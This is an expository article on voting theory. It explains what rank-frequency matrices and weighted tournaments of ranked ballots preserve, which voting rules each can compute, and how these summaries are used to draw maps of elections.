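# What positional and pairwise summaries of ranked ballots keep and lose, and which voting rules each can compute

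## Ranked ballots and three ways to summarise them

A ranked ballot lists the candidates from a voter's most preferred to least preferred. Glasgow and Minneapolis have both elected city councillors with ranked ballots. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, offers many rules for picking a winner from these ballots, and most of them ignore part of what the voters wrote. Some rules need only a count of first places, while others need only the result of each head-to-head contest between two candidates. Theorists therefore often summarise the ballots in a small table, and their choice of table determines which rules they can still apply.

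In the standard model, a *ballot* is a complete ranking without ties, and abc means a ranked first, b second and c third. A *profile* is the collection of ballots, one from each voter. There are m candidates and n voters. A *voting rule* assigns to every profile a winner or, where candidates tie, a set of winners (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, 2016). Some ties are unavoidable. If three voters cast abc, bca and cab, each candidate has one first, one second and one third place, and a rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a three-way tie.

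Now take five voters who cast abc, abc, bca, cab and bac. The most common rules give these results:

- *Plurality* elects the candidate with the most first places. Candidates a and b tie with two each.
- A *scoring rule* gives fixed points for each rank and elects the candidate with the highest total. The *Borda rule* is the scoring rule with points m−1, m−2, ..., 1, 0, so with three candidates a ballot gives 2, 1 and 0. Candidates a and b tie on 6 points, and c has 3.
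- *Plurality with runoff* elects any candidate with a majority of first places and otherwise holds a majority vote between the top two. Here a meets b and wins 3–2.
- *Instant-runoff voting* (IRV), which reformers also call ranked-choice voting, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. Candidate c goes out, the cab ballot passes to a, and a wins 3–2.

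A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority comparison. The term describes a candidate, not a voting rule, though many rules aim to elect such a candidate. In the five-voter profile, a is the Condorcet winner. The abc, bca, cab profile has none, because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Brams and Fishburn (2002) report in *Voting Procedures* that when each voter ranks three candidates at random, a Condorcet winner exists with probability 17/18 for three voters, and the probability tends to about 0.912 as the number of voters grows.

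Critics of plurality usually object that it ignores everything below first place. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, 102 voters cast abc, 101 cast bca and 100 cast cba. Plurality elects a, even though 201 of the 303 voters ranked a last.

### The three tables

The *rank-frequency matrix* is the m-by-m table of how many voters put each candidate in each rank. In the five-voter profile, candidate a is first on both abc ballots, second on cab and bac, and third on bca, so a's row is 2, 2, 1. Counting the same way gives the rows for b and c.

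| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Every row and column adds up to five, since each of the five voters ranks every candidate and fills every rank. Any scoring rule can be computed from this table alone by multiplying each entry in a candidate's row by the points for its rank and adding the results. Under Borda, candidate a scores 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 6.

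The *weighted tournament* is the table giving, for each pair of candidates, how many voters prefer the first to the second. An abc ballot adds one to each of three entries: a over b, a over c, and b over c. Running through all five ballots gives this:

| Voters who prefer | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | – | 4 |
| c | 2 | 1 | – |

Opposite entries add up to five. Some theorists write only the *margin*, the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The margins here are 1 for a over b, 1 for a over c and 3 for b over c. When every ballot is complete, the count for x over y is (n + margin)/2, so the counts can be recovered from the margins and n. For b over c, the count is (5 + 3)/2 = 4.

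The *tournament* records only which candidate a majority prefers in each pair, not the size of the majority. In the example, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, and the 4–1 result counts the same as the two 3–2 results. If n is even, a pair can tie, and the tournament records the tie.

Terminology varies. In *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections*, Boehmer, Cai and colleagues (2023) call the rank-frequency matrix a "position matrix" and the weighted tournament a "weighted majority relation". They treat the two as natural counterparts and say that theorists have studied the weighted tournament much more closely. The two summaries contain the same information when there are only two candidates, because ranking a first is then the same as preferring a to b, but they differ when there are three or more.

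### When a table is enough

A rule is *computable* from a summary if it gives the same outcome for any two profiles with the same summary. The outcome is the whole set of winners, including ties.

A procedure can compute the rule from the table alone if and only if this condition holds. *DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training neural networks to reproduce voting rules, states this equivalence. If such a procedure exists, two profiles with the same table give it the same input, so it must return the same outcome for both. Conversely, if profiles with the same table always have the same outcome, a procedure can take the table, find any profile that produces it, and return the rule's outcome on that profile.

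Proving that a table is insufficient is therefore much easier than proving that it suffices. Two profiles with the same table but different outcomes are enough to prove insufficiency, whereas proving sufficiency requires an argument that covers every profile, such as showing that scores are weighted sums of entries in the rank-frequency matrix.

The test is whether a summary contains enough information to determine the winner, however hard the winner is to compute. Stable Voting, which works by repeatedly removing candidates and checking who would win among the rest, depends only on how the pairwise margins compare in size, so the weighted tournament determines its winner. But according to *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026), finding that winner is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

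The tournament can be computed from the weighted tournament by comparing the two counts for each pair and recording which candidate has the larger one. Any rule that can be computed from the tournament can therefore also be computed from the weighted tournament. The converse is false, because a 3–2 result and a 4–1 result are recorded identically in the tournament, and some rules treat them differently.

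Neither the rank-frequency matrix nor the weighted tournament can be computed from the other, as Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Distance Measures Among Elections*, although either is enough to compute the Borda scores. For instance, a different set of five ballots produces the same rank-frequency matrix as the profile above but makes b the Condorcet winner instead of a.

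### How much smaller the tables are

There are m! = m × (m−1) × ... × 1 ways to rank m candidates. Ignoring who cast which ballot, a profile is a list of how many people cast each of the m! possible ballots. Each of the three tables has about m² entries. With three candidates, a table is no smaller than the list, since it has nine entries and there are only six possible ballots. With five candidates, there are 120 possible ballots and 25 entries, and with ten, there are 3,628,800 possible ballots and 100 entries.

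Even those small tables contain redundant entries. Once n is fixed, the last row and last column of the rank-frequency matrix follow from the others, leaving (m−1)² free entries. In the weighted tournament, the count for b over a follows from the count for a over b, leaving m(m−1)/2. With four candidates, the rank-frequency matrix has 9 free entries and the weighted tournament has 6, while the full list of ballot counts has 23.

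Boehmer and colleagues measured the loss for very small elections by listing every possible election of a given size and counting how many different tables these elections produce. They counted two elections as one if they differed only in the names of candidates and voters.

| Election size | Different elections | Different rank-frequency matrices | Different weighted tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
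| 3 candidates, 5 voters | 42 | 40 | 25 |
| 4 candidates, 4 voters | 762 | 465 | 200 |
| 4 candidates, 5 voters | 4,095 | 1,746 | 513 |

With three candidates and five voters, the rank-frequency matrix is nearly a complete record of the ballots. With a fourth candidate, the 4,095 elections share 1,746 rank-frequency matrices and only 513 weighted tournaments. The rank-frequency matrix distinguishes more elections than the weighted tournament at every size in the table, which fits its larger number of free entries. It is not the better summary for every purpose, however, because it can leave the Condorcet winner undetermined.

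### Fishburn's classes and the positionalist view

In 1977 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the pairwise information they need. *C1* rules need only the tournament. The standard example is Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by the number of rivals they beat minus the number they lose to. *C2* rules, such as minimax, need the weighted tournament. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the mildest. *C3* rules need information that the weighted tournament does not contain. Fishburn's examples include a rule by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps on the voters' ballots to beat or tie every rival.

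Fishburn's C2 excluded the rules already in C1, and Brams and Fishburn kept the exclusion when they restated the classes for rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. As Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) note in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, much of the later literature drops the exclusion, so Copeland's rule counts as both C1 and C2. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) uses "C2 rules" as another name for weighted-tournament rules. The inclusive definition is more convenient because it makes C2 the class of all rules computable from the weighted tournament.

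A rule belongs to C3 if it needs information that the pairwise counts don't contain, however little, so the three classes are not a scale from less information to more. Plurality is a C3 rule because you cannot tell from the pairwise counts how many ballots rank each candidate first, but it needs only one column of the rank-frequency matrix, which is three numbers in the running example. For this reason, William Zwicker, who wrote the chapter on voting theory in the handbook by Brandt and colleagues, objects to any suggestion that Borda, a C2 rule, needs less information than plurality. IRV is also in C3, and Matone and colleagues point out that it is not a scoring rule, so a rule can be neither a scoring rule nor computable from pairwise counts.

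The division between rank-based and pairwise rules predates Fishburn's classes. In *Positionalist Voting Functions*, Gärdenfors (1973) distinguished a *positionalist* view, that the result should depend on candidates' places in the voters' rankings, from a non-positionalist view, that it should depend on comparisons between two candidates at a time. Borda's rule is his main example of a positionalist method, and the requirement that a Condorcet winner always be elected is one of his typical non-positionalist conditions. He showed that the two views conflict by proving that, with at least three candidates and at least five voters, no rule that adds up points assigned to candidates from each ranking can always elect the Condorcet winner.

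The five-voter profile shows this for scoring rules. Candidates a and b have identical rows in the rank-frequency matrix, so every scoring rule gives them equal totals, and a cannot win alone despite beating both rivals. If two more voters join, one with abc and one with bca, a still beats b and c by 4–3 each. But a's row is now 3, 2, 2 and b's is 3, 3, 1, so b leads a by the difference between the points for second place and the points for third. Any scoring rule that gives more points for second place than for third therefore puts b ahead of a, the Condorcet winner. Brams and Fishburn present this seven-voter profile, with other letters, as an instance of a paradox that goes back to Condorcet.

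Gärdenfors used a further theorem to argue for the positionalist side. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires that the group's ordering of two candidates depend only on how each voter orders those two. Gärdenfors proved that no rule for three or more candidates and three or more voters satisfies both this condition and the Condorcet condition, and he took this to mean that an unrestricted non-positionalist view is inconsistent. But a theorist can keep the Condorcet condition and give up Arrow's by adopting Copeland's rule or minimax, both of which use only pairwise comparisons.

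## What the rank-frequency matrix keeps and loses

The rank-frequency matrix determines the totals of every scoring rule, and those totals together determine the matrix.

The totals from m−1 positional rules are enough to recover the matrix. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for any other rank, so a candidate's plurality total is the first entry in their row. The second entry is their total under the rule that gives one point for each of the top two ranks, minus their plurality total. The third entry is their total under the rule that gives a point for each of the top three ranks, minus their top-two total, and so on up to rank m−1. The plurality totals of all candidates add up to n, and subtracting a candidate's other entries from n gives the last one.

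In a small election, the scores from a single scoring rule can be enough to recover the whole rank-frequency matrix. Suppose first place is worth 100 points, second place 10 and third place 1. The five ballots abc, abc, bca, cab and bac then give a and b 221 points each and c 113 points, and the digits of each total are that candidate's row in the matrix. This works for up to nine voters, because every entry is then a single digit.

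Knowing the winners under every scoring rule is not enough to rebuild the matrix. If every voter cast their ballot twice, the winners would stay the same, but every entry in the matrix would double.

### Three scoring rules, three winners

The matrix determines the totals of every scoring rule, so it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of rule. *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory* (Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues, 2007) borrows an example from the mathematician Donald Saari in which eleven voters rank three candidates: 3 vote abc, 2 acb, 2 bca and 4 cba. Multiplying all the points by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the winner. So any three-candidate scoring rule that gives first place more points than last, and second place no more than first and no fewer than last, is equivalent to one that gives 1, s and 0 points,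 where 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

| | First | Second | Third | Total with points 1, s, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| b | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 + 7s |
| c | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 + 4s |

At s = 0 the rule is plurality, and a wins with 5 points to c's 4 and b's 2. At s = 1/2 it is the Borda rule with the points halved, and c wins with 6 to b's 5.5 and a's 5. At s = 1 each voter gives a point to everyone except their least favourite, and b wins with 9 to c's 8 and a's 5. Candidate c overtakes a at s = 1/4, where 4 + 4s = 5, and b overtakes c at s = 2/3, where 2 + 7s = 4 + 4s. Saari comments that in such cases an election result may reflect the choice of procedure more than the views of the voters.

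The choice of s does not always matter, and we can also tell from the matrix when it doesn't. Summing each row from the left turns the kth entry into the number of voters who rank the candidate in their top k. In Saari's example the cumulative rows are 5, 5, 11 for a, 2, 9, 11 for b, and 4, 8, 11 for c. A scoring total is a weighted sum of these cumulative entries, where the weight on the top-k count is the points for rank k minus the points for rank k+1. The points for last place add the same amount to every candidate's total. With points 1, s, 0 the weights are 1−s and s, so b's total is 2(1−s) + 9s = 2 + 7s, as before. Under Borda every weight is 1.

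These weights are all nonnegative if a lower rank never earns more points than a higher one. So if candidate x has at least as many top-k places as candidate y for every k, no such scoring rule can put y ahead of x. In Saari's example, the candidate in each pair with more first places has fewer top-two places, so this result rules out none of the three as winner.

### Bucklin and other rules that use cumulative rows

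Some rules use the cumulative rows without being scoring rules. The best known is Bucklin's rule, which elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, if there is one. Otherwise it counts how many voters rank each candidate in their top two, then in their top three, and so on until someone passes half. If several pass half at the same stage, a common version elects the one with the highest count. In Saari's example a candidate needs 6 of the 11 voters. Nobody has 6 first places, but in the top-two counts b has 9 and c has 8, so b wins.

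The rank-frequency matrix is enough to compute every scoring rule and some other rules. Bucklin's rule is not a scoring rule, because the ballots determine how many ranks are counted. But it uses only the number of ballots that place each candidate at or above a given rank, which is a sum of matrix entries. The matrix is also enough to compute the rule that elects the candidate with the most first places, breaks ties by second places, and continues down the ranks.

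### Every balanced table comes from an election

Any square table of non-negative whole numbers whose rows and columns all have the same sum is the rank-frequency matrix of some set of ballots. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds such ballots, and credits the result to Leep and Myerson, who proved it in 1999 for what they called semi-magic squares.

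The algorithm removes one ballot from the table at a time. A ballot puts each candidate in a different rank, so it uses one cell in each row and one in each column. To remove a ballot, we need to find m such cells that all contain at least 1. We can represent the table as a graph with candidates on one side and ranks on the other, where a line connects a candidate to a rank if their cell is positive. We then need a *perfect matching*, a set of lines that pairs every candidate with a different rank.

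Hall's marriage theorem guarantees a perfect matching if every group of r candidates has lines to at least r ranks. The rows of any r candidates add up to r × n votes, all in the columns of the ranks to which these candidates have lines. Each column holds only n votes, so there must be at least r such ranks, and a perfect matching exists. Removing the matching's ballot lowers every row sum and column sum by one. The smaller table is still balanced, so the same argument applies again, and the table is empty after n rounds.

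It is quicker to take out as many copies of each ballot as the matrix allows, because each round then turns at least one more cell to zero. Boehmer and colleagues show that, with m candidates, at most m² − 2m + 2 different rankings are needed. For ten candidates that is 82 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. So even if thousands of voters all rank ten candidates differently, an election with at most 82 different rankings has the same matrix.

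Here is how the peeling goes for the five ballots abc, abc, bca, cab and bac. The rows of their matrix are 2, 2, 1 for a, the same for b, and 1, 1, 3 for c. Taking out one abc ballot leaves this table:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If we take out a second abc, the remaining three ballots must be bca, cab and bac, which gives the original profile. If we take out acb instead, the remaining three must be cba, bac and bac.

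### Two profiles with the same matrix

Call the original profile P and the new one Q. They have the same rank-frequency matrix, but their pairwise results are different.

| | P: abc, abc, bca, cab, bac | Q: abc, bac, bac, acb, cba |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | a wins 3–2 | b wins 3–2 |
| a against c | a wins 3–2 | a wins 4–1 |
| b against c | b wins 4–1 | b wins 3–2 |
| Condorcet winner | a | b |
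| Plurality, Borda, Bucklin | a and b tie | a and b tie |
| Instant-runoff voting | a | b |
| Plurality with runoff | a | b |

IRV cannot be computed from the rank-frequency matrix, because the matrix does not link a ballot's first place to its second. The matrix has one first place for c and two each for a and b, so c is eliminated first. The vote from c's ballot then passes to the candidate ranked second on it. That ballot is cab in P, so the vote passes to a, but it is cba in Q, so the vote passes to b. Plurality with runoff cannot be computed from the matrix for the same reason.

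A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it elects only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Such a rule must elect a in P and b in Q. Since P and Q have the same rank-frequency matrix, no Condorcet-consistent rule can be computed from it. This excludes Copeland's rule, minimax and Dodgson's rule, among many others.

The example extends to any number of candidates from three up and any odd number of voters from five up. Extra candidates can go at the bottom of every ballot in a fixed order. Extra voters can come in pairs who vote abc and cba, with the same number of pairs in each profile, since the two ballots cancel out in every pairwise contest. The example also goes further than Gärdenfors's theorem, which covers only rules that add up points, because P and Q exclude every rule that works from the matrix, including Bucklin's.

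Q is P with a and b swapped. Candidates a and b have identical rows, so the swap leaves the matrix unchanged, but it changes the Condorcet winner from a to b. The same happens in any election where the Condorcet winner has the same row as another candidate.

### What exactly is lost with three candidates

Replacing the ballots abc, bca and cab in P with acb, bac and cba also gives Q. Both sets of three put each candidate once in each rank, so the matrix doesn't change. *Lattice path enumeration for semi-magic squares of size three* (2021) states that this exchange accounts for all the ambiguity in three-by-three tables, so any two three-candidate profiles with the same matrix differ only by some number of these exchanges.

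In the pairwise contests, the exchange moves one vote from a to b, one from b to c and one from c to a. Each candidate gains a vote against one rival and loses one against the other, so the Borda totals do not change. With three candidates, then, the only quantity the matrix leaves open is how far the voters lean towards the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or towards its reverse.

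The number of profiles that share a three-candidate matrix is the smallest of the abc, bca and cab counts, plus the smallest of the acb, bac and cba counts, plus 1. For P this gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so P and Q are the only profiles with their matrix. Saari's eleven voters cast no cab or bac ballots, so their profile gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Their matrix therefore determines the ballots completely, and so it determines the winner under every voting rule that treats voters alike.

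With four candidates, the ballot counts have 23 free entries and the matrix has 9, which leaves 14 independent ways to change the ballots without changing the matrix, compared with one for three candidates. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the ballots abcd, acbd and dbca have the same matrix as abcd, abcd and dcba. All three voters submit different rankings in the first election, while two submit the same ranking in the second, so renaming the candidates cannot turn one election into the other.

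### Counting the elections behind a matrix

Peeling quickly finds one election for any matrix, but counting all the elections that match the matrix is much harder. In their 2023 paper on position matrices, Boehmer and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-complete problem.

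Counting the elections that have a given rank-frequency matrix is hard even with only three voters. Suppose the matrix contains only 0s and 1s, with exactly three 1s in every row and column. An election with this matrix divides the 1s among three ballots. If we give each ballot its own colour (red, blue or green) and colour its 1s to match, no row or column repeats a colour. Each election corresponds to six such colourings, because there are six ways to assign the three colours to the ballots. Multiplying the number of elections by six therefore gives the number of colourings, which Boehmer and colleagues proved is #P-hard to compute.

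The natural way to sample uniformly from the elections with a given matrix needs these counts at every step. Boehmer and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out another uniform method, but they expect that finding one would take new ideas, since similar sampling problems have remained unsolved for years. They used a simpler sampler that removes ballots from the matrix by choosing perfect matchings at random. It can produce every election with the given matrix, but not with equal probability.

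### How different the elections can be

Boehmer and colleagues then measured how much elections with the same matrix can differ. They generated 480 elections, each with 8 candidates and 80 voters, from eighteen random models. In the simplest model, each ballot is equally likely to be any ranking. In some others, voters' rankings vary around a shared central ranking. In others, voters and candidates are points in space, and each voter ranks nearer candidates higher.

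They compared elections by *swap distance*, the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one set of ballots into the other, when candidates can be renamed and ballots reordered freely. By this measure P and Q are the same election, since they differ only in names. The largest possible distance for 8 candidates and 80 voters is about 1,120 swaps.

For each of the 480 matrices, 100 pairs of elections with that matrix were sampled. For about half of the matrices, the largest distance found was more than 20% of the maximum, or nearly three swaps per ballot. In all of these matrices, every candidate takes every rank about equally often. Elections with the same matrix were much more alike when the ballots were close to unanimous. The true largest distances may be higher, since the samples could have missed the most distant pairs. For a smaller set of elections, with 4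 candidates and 16 voters, every election behind each matrix was listed, and the largest distances reached about 50% of the maximum.

Some kinds of structure seem to survive in the matrix. An election is *single-peaked* if the candidates can be arranged in a line, say from left to right in politics, so that each voter's top two, top three and so on always form an unbroken stretch of the line. Boehmer and colleagues took the *frequency matrix* (the rank-frequency matrix with every entry divided by n) of each of 480 simulated elections and checked, for every possible order of the candidates, whether a single-peaked election could have produced it. This was possible only when the original election was itself single-peaked, and they found the same for two other kinds of structured election. The result is not a theorem, but it suggests that unstructured ballots rarely produce the same matrix as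 structured ones.

Testing whether a list of permitted ballots can produce a given frequency matrix is easier if we allow fractions of ballots. We can then use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that can be solved quickly. If we require a fixed number of voters and exact counts, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no fast method is known.

### Who could be the Condorcet winner?

P and Q show that two candidates can each be the Condorcet winner under the same matrix. For each candidate in each of their 480 matrices, Boehmer and colleagues had a computer search for a set of ballots that had this matrix and made this candidate the Condorcet winner. On average, such ballots existed for 2.6 of the 8 candidates. In a quarter of the matrices (120), they existed for four or more candidates.

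The matrix gives little information about whether a Condorcet winner exists. Of the 480 elections, 94 had no Condorcet winner, but the matrix ruled one out in only 2 of them. In the other 92, different ballots with the same matrix would have produced a Condorcet winner. The number of possible Condorcet winners generally rose as the candidates' ranks became more evenly spread, though it dropped slightly for the most even matrices. These counts and the tests for structured elections gave similar results with 4 and 8 candidates and with 40, 80 and 160 voters.

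Their searches worked for elections of this size, but in 2023 it was an open question whether there is a fast way, in general, to decide if a given candidate can be the Condorcet winner under a given matrix. They proved that the problem is NP-hard if the ballots must come from a specified list.

They also found a quick test that rules out many candidates as the Condorcet winner. Suppose w is the Condorcet winner. Each rival ranks above w on fewer than half of the n ballots, so at most (n−1)/2 of them, rounded down. If a rival appears in the top i ranks on more ballots than that, w must rank above the rival on at least the extra ballots. The room for this is limited, because if w is at rank k on a ballot, only i−k places in the top i lie below w.

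To write this as a formula, let T(j, i) be the number of voters who rank candidate j in their top i, and let x(w, k) be the number who put w at rank k exactly. Let S be any set of rivals of w, and |S| the number of candidates in it. If w is the Condorcet winner, then for every S and every i:

sum of T(j, i) over all j in S ≤ |S| × ⌊(n−1)/2⌋ + sum over k < i of x(w, k) × min(|S|, i−k)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The last term counts the places below w, and the minimum is needed because a ballot can't place more than |S| members of S there.

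In Saari's eleven-voter example, where ⌊(n−1)/2⌋ is 5, the test rules out candidates a and b as Condorcet winners. For a, let S be b and c, and let i = 2. Together b and c have 9 + 8 = 17 places in the top two. The right-hand side is only 15, made up of 2 × 5 for the ballots on which they may stand above a, plus 5 for the ballots that put a first and so have one place left in the top two. For b, let S be c alone, again with i = 2. Candidate c has 8 places in the top two, but the right-hand side is only 5 + 2 = 7. Candidate c passes every version of the test and is the Condorcet winner, beating both a and b by 6–5.

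For each i and each size of S, a computer needs to check only the set of rivals with the most places in the top i, because the right-hand side depends only on the size of S. A candidate can pass the test without being a possible Condorcet winner, but this happened for only 6 of the 3,840 candidates across the 480 matrices.

### Maps of elections

These questions matter in practice because researchers use the matrix to draw *maps of elections*, in which each point is an election and similar elections lie close together. Someone testing a new algorithm can use the map to check that the test elections are varied, or colour the points by running time to see where the algorithm is slow.

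Szufa and colleagues describe how to make one. They start with the frequency matrices, so that the number of voters doesn't matter. To compare a candidate in one election with a candidate in another, they use the *earth mover's distance* between the two rows. This is the least total movement needed to turn one row into the other, where moving one vote by one rank counts as 1. Changing the row 2, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 3, for example, takes 3, because one vote moves down two ranks and another moves down one. The cumulative rows, 2, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 5, give the same answer, because the differences between them add up to 3. Szufa and colleagues then pair each candidate in one election with a candidate in the other so that the sum of these distances is as small as possible. That sum is the *positionwise distance* between the two elections. Finally, an algorithm places the elections as points on a flat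 page so that the distances between the points match the positionwise distances as closely as it can.

Most of these researchers would rather use the swap distance, which is zero only when two elections are identical after renaming candidates and reordering voters, but it takes too long to compute. A map based on the swap distance and one similar measure, for elections with only 10 candidates and 50 voters, took several weeks on a powerful computing cluster. Positionwise maps for 100 candidates and 100 voters take at most a few hours on a desktop computer. *How Similar Are Two Elections?* (2026) reports that the usual workarounds, such as settling for approximate answers, do not make the swap distance practical. A distance based on the weighted tournament would not help, because Szufa and colleagues note that computing it is NP-complete. On 340 varied elections, the positionwise and swap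 distances had a correlation of 0.745, which is strong but leaves room for large errors on individual pairs.

The maps have fixed landmarks, including ID (identity), where all voters cast the same ballot, and UN (uniformity), where every candidate takes every rank equally often. The matrix is worst at distinguishing elections near UN. The three ballots abc, bca and cab give a matrix with a third of the votes in every cell, and so does an election in which each of the six possible ballots appears once. The map puts both at the same point, although the majorities in the first run in a cycle by 2–1 margins and every pairwise contest in the second is a tie. Szufa and colleagues call this an inherent flaw of the method. Their own maps place completely random elections next to highly structured ones in which the candidates sit around a circle and each voter ranks them outwards from a favourite.

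In their 2021 paper, Boehmer and colleagues observed that if every entry in a matrix is at least t, the first t ballots can be anything and peeling will still find ballots to complete the election. A matrix with large entries can therefore always come from a wide range of elections. Their test data partly reassured them, because 69% of the matrices for 10 candidates and 100 voters contained a zero and the smallest entries in the others averaged 2.61. But they warned that a matrix with zeros can also come from very different elections, and the swap distances measured in 2023 suggest they were right.

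A map's reliability therefore depends on what the researcher plots on it. Szufa and colleagues colour one map by the winner's Borda score and find that the scores tend to rise from UN towards ID. This colouring is reliable because any two elections with the same matrix have the same Borda scores. If they coloured the map by whether a Condorcet winner exists, two elections at the same point could need different colours. Boehmer and colleagues conclude that the maps are convenient for some experiments and may be of limited value for others, and they leave the question of what the unsuitable experiments have in common to later work.

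Many real voters rank only a few candidates, which also complicates the picture. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) compares a positionwise map of real elections with a map based on another distance. Many elections are much closer to UN on the positionwise map than on the other, including political elections in Glasgow and New South Wales, where voters often list only their top few choices. The paper attributes the difference to how the two distances treat these short ballots. An election can therefore end up near UN because its voters left most of the ballot blank, even if they largely agreed about the candidates they ranked.

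## What the weighted tournament keeps and loses

Unlike the rank-frequency matrix, the weighted tournament determines the Condorcet winner, if there is one. A candidate is the Condorcet winner exactly when all the margins in their row are positive. But the weighted tournament doesn't record ranks. A ballot with x first and y second adds one vote for x over y, and so does a ballot with x ninth and y tenth.

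### Counts and margins

The table can list counts or margins, and a few rules need the counts. On complete ballots, the two counts for a pair add up to n, so every margin has the same parity as n.

The margins thus show whether n is odd or even, and n is at least the largest margin, but they do not determine n. Adding a reversal pair, such as abc and cba, gives each side of every pairwise contest one more vote and changes no margin. For example, a single abc ballot has the same margins as the three ballots abc, abc and cba. In both elections, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c by one vote, but the counts are 1–0 in the first and 2–1 in the second.

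The *Pareto rule* treats these two elections differently. It elects every candidate unless there is a rival whom all voters prefer. With the single ballot abc, it elects only a. With abc, abc and cba, it elects all three candidates, because the third voter reverses the others' ranking and so no preference is unanimous. A rule with a quota also needs the number of voters on each side, not just the margin. If x defeats y only when at least two thirds of the voters prefer x, a margin of 1 is enough with one voter or three, but not with five.

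Most familiar rules have no such threshold and only compare the contests with one another. Since n is the same in every contest, the contest with the larger count also has the larger margin, so minimax finds the same winner from either table. This equivalence requires complete ballots, because the two counts for a pair may not add up to n when voters can leave candidates tied or unranked.

Theorists call a rule *margin-based*, or pairwise, if any two profiles with the same margins give the same outcome. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, mentions a third name, C1.5, because these rules fall between Fishburn's classes C1, whose rules need only the tournament, and C2.

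### Any table with the right parity can occur

The margins must be all even or all odd, and this is the only restriction on them. Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*, proved that any margins meeting this condition can be produced by some set of complete ballots. McGarvey had shown in 1953 that every pattern of pairwise wins and losses can occur, and the same construction proves both results.

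Let L be any ordering of the candidates other than x and y. Take two ballots:

- x, then y, then the others in the order L
- the others in the reverse of L, then x, then y

Suppose one voter ranks x first, y second, and the remaining candidates in some order L, while another ranks the remaining candidates in the reverse of L, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, which raises the margin of x over y by 2. They disagree about every other pair, so the other margins don't change.

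If all the margins are even, we can build the table one pair of candidates at a time, adding m/2 copies of each of the two ballots for a margin of m. If all the margins are odd, we start with any single ballot, which makes every margin 1 or −1. The differences from the target margins are then even, so we can fill them in the same way.

For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 1. The ballot abc gives the first two margins but puts a ahead of c by 1. Adding the ballots cab and bca shifts that margin by 2 towards c and leaves the other two unchanged. The three ballots together are the standard example of a majority cycle.

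McGarvey's theorem follows from the even case alone. Giving every winner a margin of 2 takes two ballots per pair of candidates, or m(m−1) ballots for m candidates. The number of voters n is at least the largest margin, so a table with a margin of a million requires at least a million ballots. Brandt and colleagues note in their handbook that a weighted tournament can therefore be exponentially shorter to write down than any profile that produces it.

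The theorem lets theorists choose margins without finding ballots that produce them, and the handbook uses it this way to prove that certain winners are hard to compute. It does not apply when the number of voters, n, is fixed in advance. For example, three voters can't produce a cycle with margins of 3, 3 and 3, because if all three prefer a to b and b to c, they also prefer a to c. In general, a ballot can agree with at most two of the three steps of a cycle, so the three margins add up to at most n. Margins of 3, 3 and 3 therefore need at least nine voters, and three ballots each of abc, bca and cab produce them.

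### Six rules that need only the margins

Let M(x, y) be the margin of x over y, so M(y, x) = −M(x, y). All of these rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, but they differ in how they handle cycles.

- *Minimax* elects the candidate x for whom the smallest of the margins M(x, y), over all rivals y, is as large as possible.
- *Kemeny's rule* chooses the ranking of the candidates with the largest total of M(x, y) over all pairs where x stands above y. The winner is the candidate at the top.
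- *Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the pairwise wins from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each win unless this would complete a cycle with the wins already accepted. The accepted wins give a ranking, and the top candidate is elected.
- *Schulze's rule* also looks at indirect wins. A path from x to y is a chain of candidates that starts at x and ends at y, and its strength is the smallest margin along the chain. Let S(x, y) be the strength of the strongest path from x to y. The rule elects x if S(x, y) ≥ S(y, x) for every rival y.
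- *Split Cycle* lets x defeat y only if M(x, y) is positive and larger than S(y, x). In other words, it throws out the weakest win in every cycle, and then elects everyone who is left undefeated.
- *Black's rule* elects the Condorcet winner if one exists and otherwise the candidate with the highest Borda score. When margins are used, the Borda score of x is the sum of M(x, y) over all rivals.

Kemeny's rule is usually stated differently, as choosing the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. A ranking that places x above y disagrees on that pair with every voter who prefers y to x, and there are (n + M(y, x))/2 such voters. The total number of disagreements is the sum of these counts over all pairs, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements is also the one with the largest total margin.

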